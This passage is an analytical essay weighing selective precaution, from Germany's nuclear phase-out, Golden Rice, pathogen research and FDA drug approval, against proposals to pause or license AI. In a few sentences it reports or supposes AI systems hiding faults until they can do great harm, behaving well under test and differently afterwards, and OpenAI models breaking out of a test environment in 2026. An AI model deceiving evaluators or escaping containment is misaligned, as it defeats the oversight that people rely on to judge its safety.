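Shortly before the Fukushima accident, the German government had decided to keep its newest reactors running into the 2030s. Germany had no accident of its own, but an estimated 250,000 people protested after Fukushima, and by May 2011 the government had returned to an earlier plan to close all its reactors by 2022. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) studied the closure of the first ten of the country's 17 reactors, between 2011 and 2017, in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*.

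Germany was also building wind and solar power quickly, so a simple comparison of the country before and after 2011 would mislead. The economists instead trained a machine-learning model to predict each power station's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, the weather and other conditions. They then compared its predictions for two scenarios, one with the reactors closed and one with them open.

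By their estimate, the closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, and hard coal replaced more than half of it. Most of the rest came from gas and imports. The closures raised carbon dioxide emissions from power stations by 13 per cent, and the additional air pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year.

The economists put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) breaks this down into $8.7 billion for the deaths (valued at $7.9 million each), $1.8 billion for climate damage, and $1.6 billion for more expensive electricity. It puts the benefit from avoided accidents and nuclear waste at less than $200 million a year, so the costs were at least 60 times as large. The count of deaths leaves out people in neighbouring countries who breathed the same smoke.

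The published version of *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022) gives a lower figure of €3 to €8 billion a year. The switch from dollars to euros explains little of the drop, because $12 billion was worth more than €10 billion in 2017. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, describes two revisions that probably explain more of it. The data now run to 2019, and the estimates allow for the possibility that the closures made Germany invest in renewable power sooner, whereas the working paper's main estimate assumed that they did not affect renewables. After Fukushima the government raised its 2020 target for renewables from 30 to 35 per cent of electricity, a difference that the working paper puts at roughly 30 terawatt-hours a year. If the closures caused some of that increase, renewables replaced part of the lost nuclear power and coal replaced less of it.

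The revision makes the closures look like a smaller mistake, but still a mistake. Suppose a serious accident would cost Germany €200 billion. At a cost of €3 billion a year, closing ten reactors would be worthwhile only if it prevented such an accident about every 67 years. Worldwide, Chernobyl and Fukushima are the only accidents on that scale in well over 10,000 years of combined reactor operation. At that rate, ten reactors would have one every 500 years or more.

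WePlanet's *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) gives a higher estimate of 24,000 premature deaths, or about 1,600 a year since 2011. WePlanet campaigns for nuclear power, so the economists' lower figure is safer to use.

The policy was popular for years, and 81 per cent of Germans supported it in a 2015 survey. By the time the last reactors closed in April 2023, a majority opposed it, according to a poll for the broadcaster ARD. Deschenes, writing a year earlier, suggested that the policy was popular partly because a nuclear accident is visible, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power station. This supports the accelerationists' suspicion that people can prefer the deadlier option for years without noticing. The German public also worried more about a meltdown than about air pollution, which was the documented harm. That is a warning for AI ethics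 critics, who often argue that documented harms should come before speculative ones.

### Precaution or cost

Precaution clearly caused the reactor closures in Japan and Germany. Governments closed working reactors, and Jarvis and colleagues point out that the economics of nuclear power had not changed. A finished reactor is cheap to run, at about $10 per megawatt-hour in their calculations, so closing one early wastes most of what it cost to build.

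Aaronson's complaint also covers reactors that were never built, for which the evidence is weaker. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the 1979 Three Mile Island accident stopped the American reactor fleet from growing. The United States had once aimed for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and they calculate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. However, American utilities had begun cancelling reactors in the mid-1970s because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, the blog on which Scott Alexander later answered Aaronson, thinks reactors were mainly a bad investment in deregulated electricity markets and that environmental campaigners only completed their decline. The 2.3 million figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the deaths attributable to precaution than as an estimate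 of them.

Cost and precaution are also hard to separate, because safety rules raise costs. Aaronson thinks regulators in effect concluded that any reactor cheap enough to compete was not safe enough. If he is right, much of the cost came from precaution. But some of that spending must have made reactors safer. Another Astral Codex Ten reader argues that nuclear power looks so safe today partly because countries regulated it heavily and expanded it slowly. If so, its good record doesn't show that it would have been just as safe under lighter rules.

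The evidence is therefore much better for keeping reactors open than for building more. In AI, the closest parallel to closing a working reactor would be withdrawing systems that people already use safely, such as Waymo's cars or software that reads medical scans. A pause on training frontier models is more like refusing to license an untested type of reactor, and the Japanese and German studies provide little evidence about that.

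Rules for new reactors have lately become part of the argument about AI because data centres need electricity. In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute, a research group that sides with the AI ethics critics, objected to loosening nuclear safety rules in order to power AI. It asks for caution about both technologies, so the charge of selective precaution doesn't apply to it. An accelerationist can still argue that it is wrong about both, but the deaths that followed the closures in Japan and Germany don't prove this, because they happened when fossil fuels replaced reactors. A new reactor prevents such deaths if the data centre it powers would otherwise have run on coal or gas, but not if the data centre wouldn't have been built without it.

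### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answered Aaronson in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He agrees with Aaronson about reactors. He writes that pursuing nuclear power at full speed might have caused one or two more Chernobyls, but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. He also thinks excessive caution has delayed medical research and made housing unaffordable. Like Mowshowitz, he therefore has to explain why he makes an exception for AI.

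Alexander starts with the details of the technology. He argues that if Osama bin Laden opened a laboratory to make superviruses, nobody would let him continue just because people had exaggerated the dangers of earlier inventions. A faulty aeroplane or reactor does limited damage, but Alexander fears that a faulty AI could pretend to work well until it could cause far more harm, and that there might be millions of copies by then. This is his answer to anyone who judges AI only by the average record of past technologies. But he admits that opponents of every technology may have some story about why the one they oppose is special, so he offers another argument that he considers closer to his real objection.

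That argument comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of their money gamblers should stake on a favourable bet. Suppose someone has $1,000 and can bet once a day on a coin toss, doubling the stake if they guess correctly and losing it if they don't. They somehow guess correctly 75 per cent of the time, so each dollar they stake becomes $1.50 on average. The table compares three ways of playing for five days. The median is the middle result if many people played the same way.

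| Stake each day | Average result | Median result | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,003 | 0% |
| Half of what they have | $3,052 | $2,531 | 0% |
| Everything | $7,594 | $0 | 76% |

Staking everything gives the highest average, but only because 24 per cent of players win all five tosses and finish with $32,000. The others have nothing and can't play again.

The Kelly criterion picks the stake that makes money grow fastest over many bets. If a player stakes a fraction *f* of their money and wins with probability *p*, their money is multiplied by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. The best *f* is the one that maximises

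*p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*),

which is 2*p* − 1. For a 75 per cent chance of winning, that is half.

Alexander thinks of science and technology as a series of very good bets. Society lost some of them, such as leaded petrol and the drug thalidomide, which caused birth defects, but it mostly recovered and could make the next bet. Nuclear power was a bet of this kind, since even several meltdowns would have left nearly everyone alive. Taleb and his co-authors, who reserve precaution for risks of system-wide ruin, likewise don't count an ordinary reactor accident as one. But Alexander thinks people should be very reluctant to bet on a technology that could destroy the world, even when the odds are good, because that bet stakes everything at once.

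### How much the odds matter

To show how AI differs from nuclear power, Alexander imagines ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. In that case, a handful of people die in accidents and everyone else becomes safe and rich. If the ten technologies are instead like AI, with the same odds, humanity survives only if all ten go well, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

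Several readers objected that Alexander had assumed his conclusion by choosing those odds. The result depends heavily on them. If each of the ten technologies had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, humanity would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving them all. That chance rises to 82 per cent if each risk is 2 per cent, which is Aaronson's limit, to about 90 per cent if it is 1 per cent, and to 99 per cent if it is one in 1,000. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in 1,000 could accept everything Alexander says about betting and still want to build it.

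The Kelly criterion can't replace an estimate of the danger. Taken literally, it forbids staking everything unless winning is certain, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no gain can make up for that. It would have forbidden the first vaccination, which Alexander says had a minuscule chance of creating a germ that killed everyone. He doesn't want to forbid vaccination and grants that people should sometimes take such risks, so in practice he also has to ask how likely the disaster is and what people would gain, as Jones does. Jones's planner can accept some risk of extinction even with logarithmic utility, because the model gives death a utility of zero, not minus infinity.

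Alexander is still right that small risks add up. A civilisation that accepted a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each new technology would have only an even chance of surviving 69 of them. A society can survive repeated mistakes about reactors, so a policy of approving most new technologies works well for technologies like these. The same policy would eventually be fatal if even a few new technologies could kill everyone. His argument therefore shows that people could have been wrong to fear reactors without being wrong to fear AI, but it gives no reason to believe that AI could kill everyone.

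One Astral Codex Ten reader thinks the Kelly criterion supports the opposite conclusion. The criterion allows people to bet heavily over time if they split the money into small bets. The reader therefore argues that people should do some AI research, see how it goes, and do more if it goes well, and that they could have expanded nuclear power in the same way. This approach is sensible as long as small failures come before large ones and people notice them. One such failure occurred in 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Alexander fears that a more capable system would hide its faults. A run of good results would then be weaker evidence of safety for AI than for reactors.

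### The risk of going without

Other readers objected that refusing to build AI is also a bet. One argued that refusal is the real all-in bet, because people can develop a technology gradually and study its dangers as they go, while refusing completely makes sense only if they are certain the technology will go badly. That last claim is exaggerated, since a person can refuse a 10 per cent risk of death without being certain that they would die. But the reader is right that abstaining has risks, and Alexander himself finds it depressing to imagine a world that never tries to create AI and dies of something else a century or two later.

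One reader supposes a 10 per cent chance that nuclear war destroys civilisation within the next century. On the generous assumption that AI would remove that danger completely, building it would improve humanity's chance of surviving the century as long as AI itself carried a risk below 10 per cent. This is a good objection to never building AI but a much weaker one to a pause, because a ten-year delay would expose people to only about one percentage point of the danger from nuclear war. A pause that lowered the risk from AI by more than that would still improve the chance of survival.

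Forgoing more capable AI also does harm in a different way from closing reactors. After the reactors closed, people still wanted electricity, so power companies burned fuels that kill people. If nobody trains a more capable model, nothing that dangerous has to replace it. Doctors and scientists keep using the tools they have, and some people may die whom a better system would have saved. Those forgone benefits could be larger than anything Germany lost, but the number of deaths from coal smoke can't be used to estimate them.

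Germany's electricity imports offer a closer parallel. They were 37 per cent higher than they would have been without the reactor closures, and some of the electricity came from France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. A country that restricted AI while others did not might similarly end up using systems built abroad. Closing its reactors did at least put Germany farther from a possible accident, although fallout from Chernobyl had reached much of the country in 1986. A country that stopped its own AI developers would gain no protection if a foreign superintelligence caused human extinction.

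## Golden Rice, pathogen research and precaution in biotechnology

Accelerationists usually cite Golden Rice as an example of people dying because a useful technology never arrived. Scientists engineered the rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in its grain. Ordinary rice plants make it in their leaves but not in the grain. The inventors, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, had a prototype by 1999 and donated the technology to poor farmers.

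The World Health Organization estimates that lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, half of whom die within 12 months. Greenpeace has opposed Golden Rice since 2000 because it opposes all genetically modified crops. Mongabay's *Is the genetically modified nutrient rich Golden Rice as safe as promised* (2023) reports that Filipino opponents also fear for their country's rice varieties and for people's health, and say that other local crops already contain more beta-carotene.

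Supporters of Golden Rice blame its opponents for deaths, much as Andreessen blames people who slow AI. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) describes a 2016 letter in which about 100 Nobel laureates suggested that Greenpeace was committing a "crime against humanity". The laureate Richard Roberts repeated the phrase in 2023 and said the rice could save two million children a year, according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelist* (2023). In Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity*, Bjørn Lomborg wrote that eight million children had died of vitamin A deficiency during 12 years of delay, and asked whether the crop's opponents were partly responsible.

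### What India must have feared

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, approached the delay through the value of waiting for information. Their model government can introduce the rice now or wait until it learns whether its fears about the crop are justified. Let *N* be the value of the health benefits minus the cost of the programme, and *G* the irreversible harm the government fears. Starting now is worth *N* − *G*. If the government waits, there is a probability *q* that the fears turn out to be groundless and it introduces the rice late. Otherwise it never does. Starting now is better if

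*G* < *N* × [1 − *qh*/(*h* + *μ*)],

where *μ* is the discount rate and 1/*h* is the number of years the government expects to wait for an answer.

For India, the economists put *N* at $2.76 billion. They assumed an even chance that the fears were groundless, an expected wait of ten years and a discount rate of 3 per cent. Waiting is then worth about $1.07 billion, so a government that waits must fear a harm of at least $1.7 billion, or $199 million a year for a decade. These estimates use pessimistic assumptions about the rice's benefits and value a year of healthy life at only $500. With optimistic assumptions, the annual figure rises to $1.36 billion.

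The formula also subtracts the whole feared harm from the value of starting now, although the government thinks there is only an even chance that the harm is real. Weighting the harm by that chance would double the threshold to $3.4 billion. But Wesseler and Zilberman infer the fear from the delay, so their model can't show whether the fear was reasonable. Their "perceived costs" cover anything that might make a government hesitate, such as worries about re-election.

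The model also shows why a government may be most tempted to wait when it expects an answer soon. If the expected wait were two years instead of ten, fear of about $1.5 billion in harm would be enough to make it wait. Wesseler and Zilberman conclude that opponents gain most by raising new doubts just before a decision. The same reasoning favours a short AI pause if researchers are close to learning how dangerous a system is, which Bostrom expects to be the case once the system is built.

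Wesseler and Zilberman estimate that India lost 1.4 million healthy life years in a decade because of the delay, or 2 million without discounting. These figures include years lived with blindness, which count as partly lost. Wesseler and Zilberman assume that farmers could have started growing Golden Rice in 2002.

### Whether the rice was ready

The anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover disputed that date in 2016. Stone says in *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises*, from Washington University in St. Louis, that the rice had not succeeded in test plots in the Philippines, where the leading research was taking place, and had not been submitted to the country's regulator for approval. Breeders were still struggling to make it yield as much as the varieties farmers already grew. Activists destroyed one of many small test plots in 2013,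 but Stone and Glover found little evidence that activists had delayed the crop. Stone himself had argued that Golden Rice deserved a chance.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the crop by 2002 and that regulation caused the delay. Regulators approve each insertion of new genes separately, which would have made it very expensive to modify many varieties at once and keep the best. Breeders instead used a slower method, crossing a single insertion into local varieties. Wesseler and Zilberman add that heavy opposition kept India from considering the rice, and that India had also rejected a modified aubergine.

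The reply makes it plausible that precaution slowed the breeding, but an expectation from around 2000 is poor evidence of what would have happened without the rules. The 2002 rice was a weak prototype, and scientists did not announce a version with 23 times as much beta-carotene until 2005. The reply also shifts much of the blame from campaigners to regulators. The $199 million figure depends on India having had a crop to reject. When there was nothing to approve, the government was not choosing to wait, so its inaction is not evidence of how much it feared the rice.

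### A death toll that depends on a date

The latest estimate comes from Abi Olvera, research director at the Golden Gate Institute for AI. In *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard* (2026), she calculates that the campaign against the rice killed about 106,000 children (range 71,000 to 141,000) in 11 countries between 2006 and 2024. For each country and year, she estimates how many children died because they lacked vitamin A, leaving out those whom supplements already protect. She then multiplies that number by the share of farmers' rice that would have been Golden Rice and by a measure of how much it would have helped.

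Olvera assumes that the present variety was ready by 2005 and that countries would have launched it between 2006 and 2013. India, with an assumed launch in 2009, accounts for three-quarters of the deaths. She published her code, so readers can easily check the effect of changing only India's launch date.

| Launch of Golden Rice in India | Children's lives it would have saved there by 2024 |
|---|---|
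| 2009 (Olvera's assumption) | 79,000 |
| 2014 | 27,000 |
| 2019 | 4,400 |
| 2021 | 1,500 |

The toll drops this quickly because farmers adopt a new crop slowly, reaching half the eventual level after eight years in Olvera's model, and because child deaths in India are falling anyway. If no country could have started before 2021, the total for all 11 countries falls from 106,000 to about 2,000. The figures stop at 2024, so they exclude the later deaths that a continued delay will cause, which no one can blame on opponents yet.

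Even with the early dates, 106,000 is probably too high. Olvera assumes that 65 per cent of the beta-carotene survives storage, although she cites a study that found only about 13 per cent left after ten weeks. With that figure, her total would be about 40,000. She also admits that the World Health Organization's general rate for converting beta-carotene into vitamin A would roughly halve her results, though she has good reason to use a more favourable rate, which researchers measured in adults who ate Golden Rice. A bigger problem is that her model has the rice preventing 10,300 deaths in 2021, when the Global Burden of Disease project attributed only about 17,000 deaths worldwide to vitamin A deficiency. Yet the rice would supply a quarter or less of a child's daily vitamin A needs in nearly every country she covers.

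Any claim that slowing AI will kill people also needs a date when the technology would otherwise have been ready. A restriction causes only the deaths that a working system would have prevented while the restriction held it back, not those during the years engineers would have needed anyway. The date is fairly clear for driverless cars, because Waymo's are already on the road, but for an AI that cures ageing it is a forecast. Such forecasts can be wrong by well over a decade, as the breeders' forecast for Golden Rice was. The AI could also be ready sooner than forecast, in which case a pause would cause more deaths. Wesseler and Zilberman's reply applies here too, since regulation can slow the engineering itself. Accelerationists can fairly count that lost time, but they need evidence of what developers would otherwise have done.

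### Where Golden Rice stands in 2026

Precaution did eventually stop Golden Rice, when the crop was clearly ready. The Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), a government body, applied for field trials in February 2017, according to a later decision of the Philippine Court of Appeals. In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for commercial planting, according to PhilRice's *Malusog Rice*, and farmers began growing it the next year. Food regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged it safe.

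The appeals court revoked the permit in April 2024 after Greenpeace and other opponents challenged it. TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears* reports that the court found "potentially severe and grave threats" in the conflicting scientific views and banned commercial planting until government agencies submit proof of safety. That requirement is close to the Wingspread rule, under which whoever proposes an activity has to prove it safe.

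PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court in October 2024. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the court was still reviewing the case in December 2025, and Olvera describes it as still pending in 2026. Bangladesh has been considering an application since 2017. Olvera writes that no country now grows the rice commercially.

The Philippine ruling has probably caused few deaths so far. Olvera estimates that Golden Rice would save about 130 children a year there if it replaced all the rice the country grows, which implies at most about 350 deaths since April 2024. The real number is likely to be much lower, because PhilRice was aiming for only a tenth of national production within five to eight years. The delay most clearly linked to precaution therefore accounts for very little of the death toll that people usually quote.

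The Philippines has also applied precaution selectively. Filipino farmers grow genetically modified corn on 741,000 hectares, Manila Bulletin reports. In April 2026 the country approved another modified rice, with extra iron and zinc, for commercial planting, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), published by ISAAA, a group that promotes biotech crops. Courts can only rule on the cases that people bring, which explains the difference in treatment but gives no reason to think that added beta-carotene is more dangerous than added iron.

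### Dangerous pathogens and mirror bacteria

Someone can support Golden Rice and still want to stop other biotechnology. Many of the best-known AI risk advocates also worry about biology that could cause a catastrophe, which is evidence against the claim that they single out AI.

The dispute over such research began in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations might let it spread between people. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists, calling themselves the Cambridge Working Group, asked laboratories to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks and benefits. Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a specialist in health security, estimated that each year of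 such work in one laboratory would cause an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. They multiplied the small chance of an accidental pandemic by the huge number of people it could kill. Fouchier thought the chance was far smaller.

The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves. Proteins, for instance, consist of left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium, which does not exist yet, would have all its molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards mirror life, warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. It could then spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that building one was at least a decade away, but recommended that nobody try without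 strong new evidence that it would be safe.

Some of the people behind these warnings also worry about AI. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt signed the mirror-life warning and has urged scientists to stop searching for viruses that could cause pandemics. In 2023 he and his colleagues tested whether chatbots could help students without scientific training obtain such a virus. Some AI risk advocates also worry about engineered pandemics. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in ten from AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. The foundation Open Philanthropy, long one of the largest funders of AI safety research, also gave tens of millions of dollars to the health security centre that Inglesby directs.

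Most of the scientists who called for these limits, however, are biologists and health researchers, who based their view on evidence about microbes. Their warnings can't show that an AI risk advocate who has never mentioned pathogens is consistent. But they make it harder to dismiss AI risk advocates merely for wanting to restrict something nobody has built, since respected scientists with no stake in AI reasoned the same way about their own field.

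A halt to mirror bacteria is also much easier to justify than a halt to AI. The *Science* paper supported continued research on individual mirror molecules, which might make useful drugs, and identified few benefits that would require a whole mirror bacterium. The halt therefore meets Gardiner's condition that the chooser cares little about the gains given up. A pause on AI fails that condition, as Sunstein objects, so an advocate who supports both restrictions by the same rule needs a better argument for the AI pause.

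Governments can look selective in the opposite way, by being more cautious about pathogen research than about AI. In May 2025 President Trump halted federal funding for dangerous research that makes pathogens more harmful, a few months after revoking his predecessor's main order on AI safety. He could be consistent too if he thinks AI offers much larger benefits or is much less likely to cause a disaster.

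### Taleb's ruin criterion

*The Precautionary Principle*, a 2014 paper by Nassim Taleb and four co-authors, proposes a rule that can also group genetically modified crops with AI and separate both from nuclear power. Under this rule, precaution applies only to risks of ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. Whoever proposes an activity with such a risk must show with near certainty that it is safe. Ordinary risk management, which weighs costs and benefits, is enough for harm that stays local, even if it is terrible for the people nearby.

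Their reason is that small chances of ruin add up over many exposures, which is also the reason Alexander gives for treating AI differently from reactors. Benefits can't compensate for ruin in the long run, because nobody is left to enjoy them.

Taleb and his co-authors think limited use of nuclear power causes only local harm, although they would worry about hidden dangers if the world used it in very large quantities. They think genetically modified crops could cause much wider harm, because modified genes can spread to other plants, farmers everywhere may come to depend on a few varieties, and billions of people would eat the result. They argue that traditional farmers changed crops in small steps and in one place at a time, so mistakes stayed small. They compare the argument that genetically modified crops prevent hunger to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty.

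Many supporters of nuclear power also support modified crops and see opposition to either as the same superstition. Taleb's group treats the two differently but consistently, because its rule applies to risks that are both able to spread and irreversible, and it believes that only the crops meet both conditions. Three of the five authors also applied the rule in January 2020, when they called for drastic limits on travel to contain the new coronavirus while many governments still thought the danger was low.

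Taleb's group can be wrong about the facts of modified crops. Wesseler and Zilberman cite extensive reviews that found no support for claims that these crops harm human health, and point out that conventional breeding also alters plants' genes in uncontrolled ways. The group can answer that a good safety record is weak evidence against a very rare disaster. This is a fair reply, but it does not explain how a food crop that farmers have to sow and tend would ruin the whole planet. A mirror bacterium would not need farmers, and the *Science* paper describes step by step how it might escape what keeps other bacteria in check. So someone could accept the ruin criterion in full, approve of Golden Rice and reactors, and oppose mirror bacteria and superintelligence. That person would disagree with Taleb about rice, but both would be applying the criterion consistently.

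The criterion is weakest where the evidence for ruin is thin. Wesseler and Zilberman borrow an objection from van den Belt, a critic of strong precaution, who compares it to Pascal's wager that people should worship God because the possible reward is infinite. A jealous Odin might also exist and punish them for choosing the wrong god, so the same reasoning also supports not worshipping God. Similarly, if the bare possibility of ruin is enough to justify banning modified rice, then the bare possibility that a future blight will destroy every ordinary variety is enough to justify requiring it. Taleb's group can avoid this contradiction only by asking for some evidence that the path to ruin is real, and an AI risk advocate who relies on the same criterion has to provide that evidence for superintelligence.

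## Drug approval and proposals to license AI models

The charge of selective precaution is most direct in the case of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Some AI risk advocates have said that the FDA kills people by approving drugs too slowly, and some have also wanted to require government approval before companies release AI models. Accelerationists ask why anyone who thinks the FDA has been so deadly would want a similar agency for AI.

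### Who has said both things

In *Adumbrations Of Aducanumab*, the doctor and blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the FDA had killed thousands of people by needlessly delaying Covid-19 tests, and thousands more by delaying vaccines. He notes that by 1 March 2020, South Korea had tested 65,000 people and the United States had carried out 459 tests. He would make the agency as lenient as possible, even though some useless drugs would get through. He later admitted several errors in another of his examples, about a nutrient fluid for babies, so his individual examples are best treated with some caution.

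The evidence that Alexander wants AI models to require regulatory approval is weaker. In *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story* he sided with supporters of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The bill would have required large developers to write and follow safety plans, but not to wait for a regulator's permission.

Zvi Mowshowitz comes closer to holding both positions. Aiyen, a LessWrong commenter critical of the FDA, recommends his posts on the agency as a collection of examples. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier*, Mowshowitz wrote that the testing programme President Trump set up in June 2026 was licensing in all but name. He preferred it to nothing and wanted Congress to turn it into law, but he feared that officials would stall releases, favour some companies and keep the results secret.

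*The Regulatory Option*, a LessWrong post whose writer thought humanity's chances of surviving AI were close to zero, cites Alexander on the harm the FDA does and then proposes an FDA for AI because it would do the same harm to AI research. The writer wants as many vague rules and pointless forms as possible. The two positions are consistent because the writer believes that such agencies stall production, which is bad if the product is medicine and good if it is a machine that will kill everyone. But the argument confirms the accelerationists' suspicion that licensing can work as a disguised ban, and an advocate who presents licensing as a fair test of safety can't also use it.

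Aiyen replied that the proposal could easily backfire by obstructing research on making AI safe. The writer took this seriously and admitted that DeepMind could afford to comply with rules that might shut down a small safety institute. Aiyen opposes an FDA for AI out of fear of both AI and the FDA.

Many other people have proposed licensing and have not, as far as the record shows, complained about slow drug approval. The AI Now Institute lists several of them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency to license the most capable systems, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two co-authors proposed drug-style trials for algorithms. Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour human challenge trials for vaccines, want superintelligence banned rather than licensed. Critics therefore have to support the charge separately for each person they accuse.

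### The two mistakes a regulator can make

A regulator can cause deaths either by approving a harmful product or by holding back a good one, as Sunstein's example of the heart drug showed, but people notice the two mistakes very differently.

If the FDA approves a drug that causes strokes, doctors can identify the patients who had strokes after taking it. Their families can sue, and Congress can question the official who approved it. If the FDA holds back a heart drug that works, people die of heart disease, as they would have if nobody had invented it. Their families don't know that a drug could have saved them, and statisticians can only estimate how many it would have saved. Critics of the FDA call these victims the "invisible graveyard".

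Alexander thinks FDA officials respond sensibly to a public that will demand they be punished for approving one dangerous drug but will hardly notice if a hundred others are approved late. He cites an analysis by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat which, in his summary, found the agency slightly too lenient for a few diseases but much too strict overall.

The same bias may be weaker for AI. Future patients don't know which drug they are missing, but when the government held back an OpenAI model in June 2026, Altman announced the delay himself and millions of users knew what they were waiting for. No one can see the cures that scientists might have found with the model, but a regulator who delays a popular AI product can still expect complaints from users, investors and possibly the president.

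### How irreversible harm changes the threshold

Suppose a regulator can approve a product now or test it for another year, and the tests would show for certain whether it is harmful. Let *h* be the probability that it is harmful, *b* the number of lives a good product would save during that year, and *L* the number a harmful one would take if the regulator approved it now. By the same expected-value reasoning as for building AI, approving it now is better if

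*h* < *b*/(*b* + *L*).

The table applies this rule to a drug that saves 1,000 people a year if it is good and kills 1,000 a year if it is bad, and to an AI system that might kill all eight billion people. The numbers are illustrative.

| Product | Lives saved in the year if good | Lives lost if harmful | Approve now if the chance of harm is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that the regulator withdraws after six months if it is harmful | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
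| Drug whose harm goes unnoticed for 20 years | 1,000 | 20,000 | 4.8% |
| AI that might cause extinction | 1 million | 8 billion | 0.0125% |
| AI that might cause extinction but would otherwise prevent every death | 62 million | 8 billion | 0.77% |

A regulator that can quickly withdraw a drug should approve it even when it is more likely to be harmful than not, which is roughly Alexander's view of the FDA. Under the same rule, if approving an AI could be an irreversible mistake, the regulator should approve it only when the risk is very low, even if the AI would otherwise save as many lives as anyone could hope for. An advocate can therefore want faster drug approval and slower AI approval while applying one rule to both, though she still needs a defensible estimate of *h*.

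The example also assumes that the tests work. If a year of testing would catch only one in ten of the AI systems that would cause extinction, waiting prevents a tenth of the expected loss, and the threshold in the third row rises tenfold, to about 0.125 per cent. If no test can distinguish a safe system from a lethal one, the delay loses a year of benefits without showing the regulator which systems are safe. Advocates of licensing therefore need to show both that AI systems could be dangerous and that tests can identify the dangerous ones.

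### Whether approval would work for AI

Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine this problem in more detail than most people on either side. Carpenter has written a history of drug regulation at the FDA. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The power to refuse makes companies test more thoroughly than they otherwise would, partly because they will soon need the same regulator to approve another drug and don't want to antagonize it.

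Drug approval works because a molecule stays the same from one patient to the next, so the FDA can pool evidence from thousands of patients. But other companies can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after its release, and either may change what it can do. The regulator then has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one, and tests of the original may reveal little about the modified version.

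A drug that fails its trials is usually harmless in storage, but someone can steal or copy a dangerous AI model that no company has released. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether companies should need approval before training a model as well as before selling it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during one of OpenAI's internal tests and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A rule requiring approval before release would not have stopped it.

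Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of good tests perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug regulators know that many medicines damage the liver, how to measure the damage and how many patients a trial needs to detect it. Nobody knows this much about the possible harms of AI, and some of them may be harms nobody has imagined. AI companies rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but testers mostly look for failures they can think of. Financial regulators had the same difficulty before the 2008 crisis, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

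Harms from AI models can also cross borders, so unless other countries adopted similar rules, requiring approval in the United States would protect Americans much less than drug approval does.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval, and point out that the FDA gained its present powers gradually. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from sale, review before sale followed in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. European countries long had weaker rules but moved towards the American ones, which is some evidence against the fear that countries will compete by loosening their rules. Training a frontier model also takes so much computing power that data centre owners could probably detect it. Milder rules, such as a duty to register models and report incidents, could help regulators learn what to test for.

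Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge a weakness in this gradual approach. Drug regulators learned a good deal from disasters, but nobody could learn from an irreversible one. A regulator that acts earlier, however, has to act without good tests. To be honest about this, advocates should probably present early licensing as a way to gain time and force companies to develop tests, rather than as proof that an approved model is safe.

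### The case against an FDA for AI

In a 2023 passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, the policy analysts Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called licensing AI models a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" that would end America's lead in computing. Chilson's more recent *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that approval would fail even when judged on safety.

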